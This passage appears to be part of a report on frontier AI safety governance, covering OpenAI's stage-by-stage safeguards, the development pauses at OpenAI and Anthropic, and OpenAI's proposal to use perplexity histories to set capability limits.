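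In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for each stage of a model's life. It emphasises containment during research, then alignment testing and close monitoring once staff start using the model internally. A developer who leaves most alignment testing until internal use has fewer chances to stop a bad run early, though containment limits the harm it can do.

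By December, both OpenAI and Anthropic were describing delays. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, since it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying similar standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, so the delay isn't evidence that a model failed a test.

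OpenAI also published a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed using it with other tests to set limits on capability. In principle, such a history could show whether progress slowed after a pause or a change in filtering. But outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Models learn much of that reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI paused, so a pause could slow a model's progress without much effect on its perplexity.
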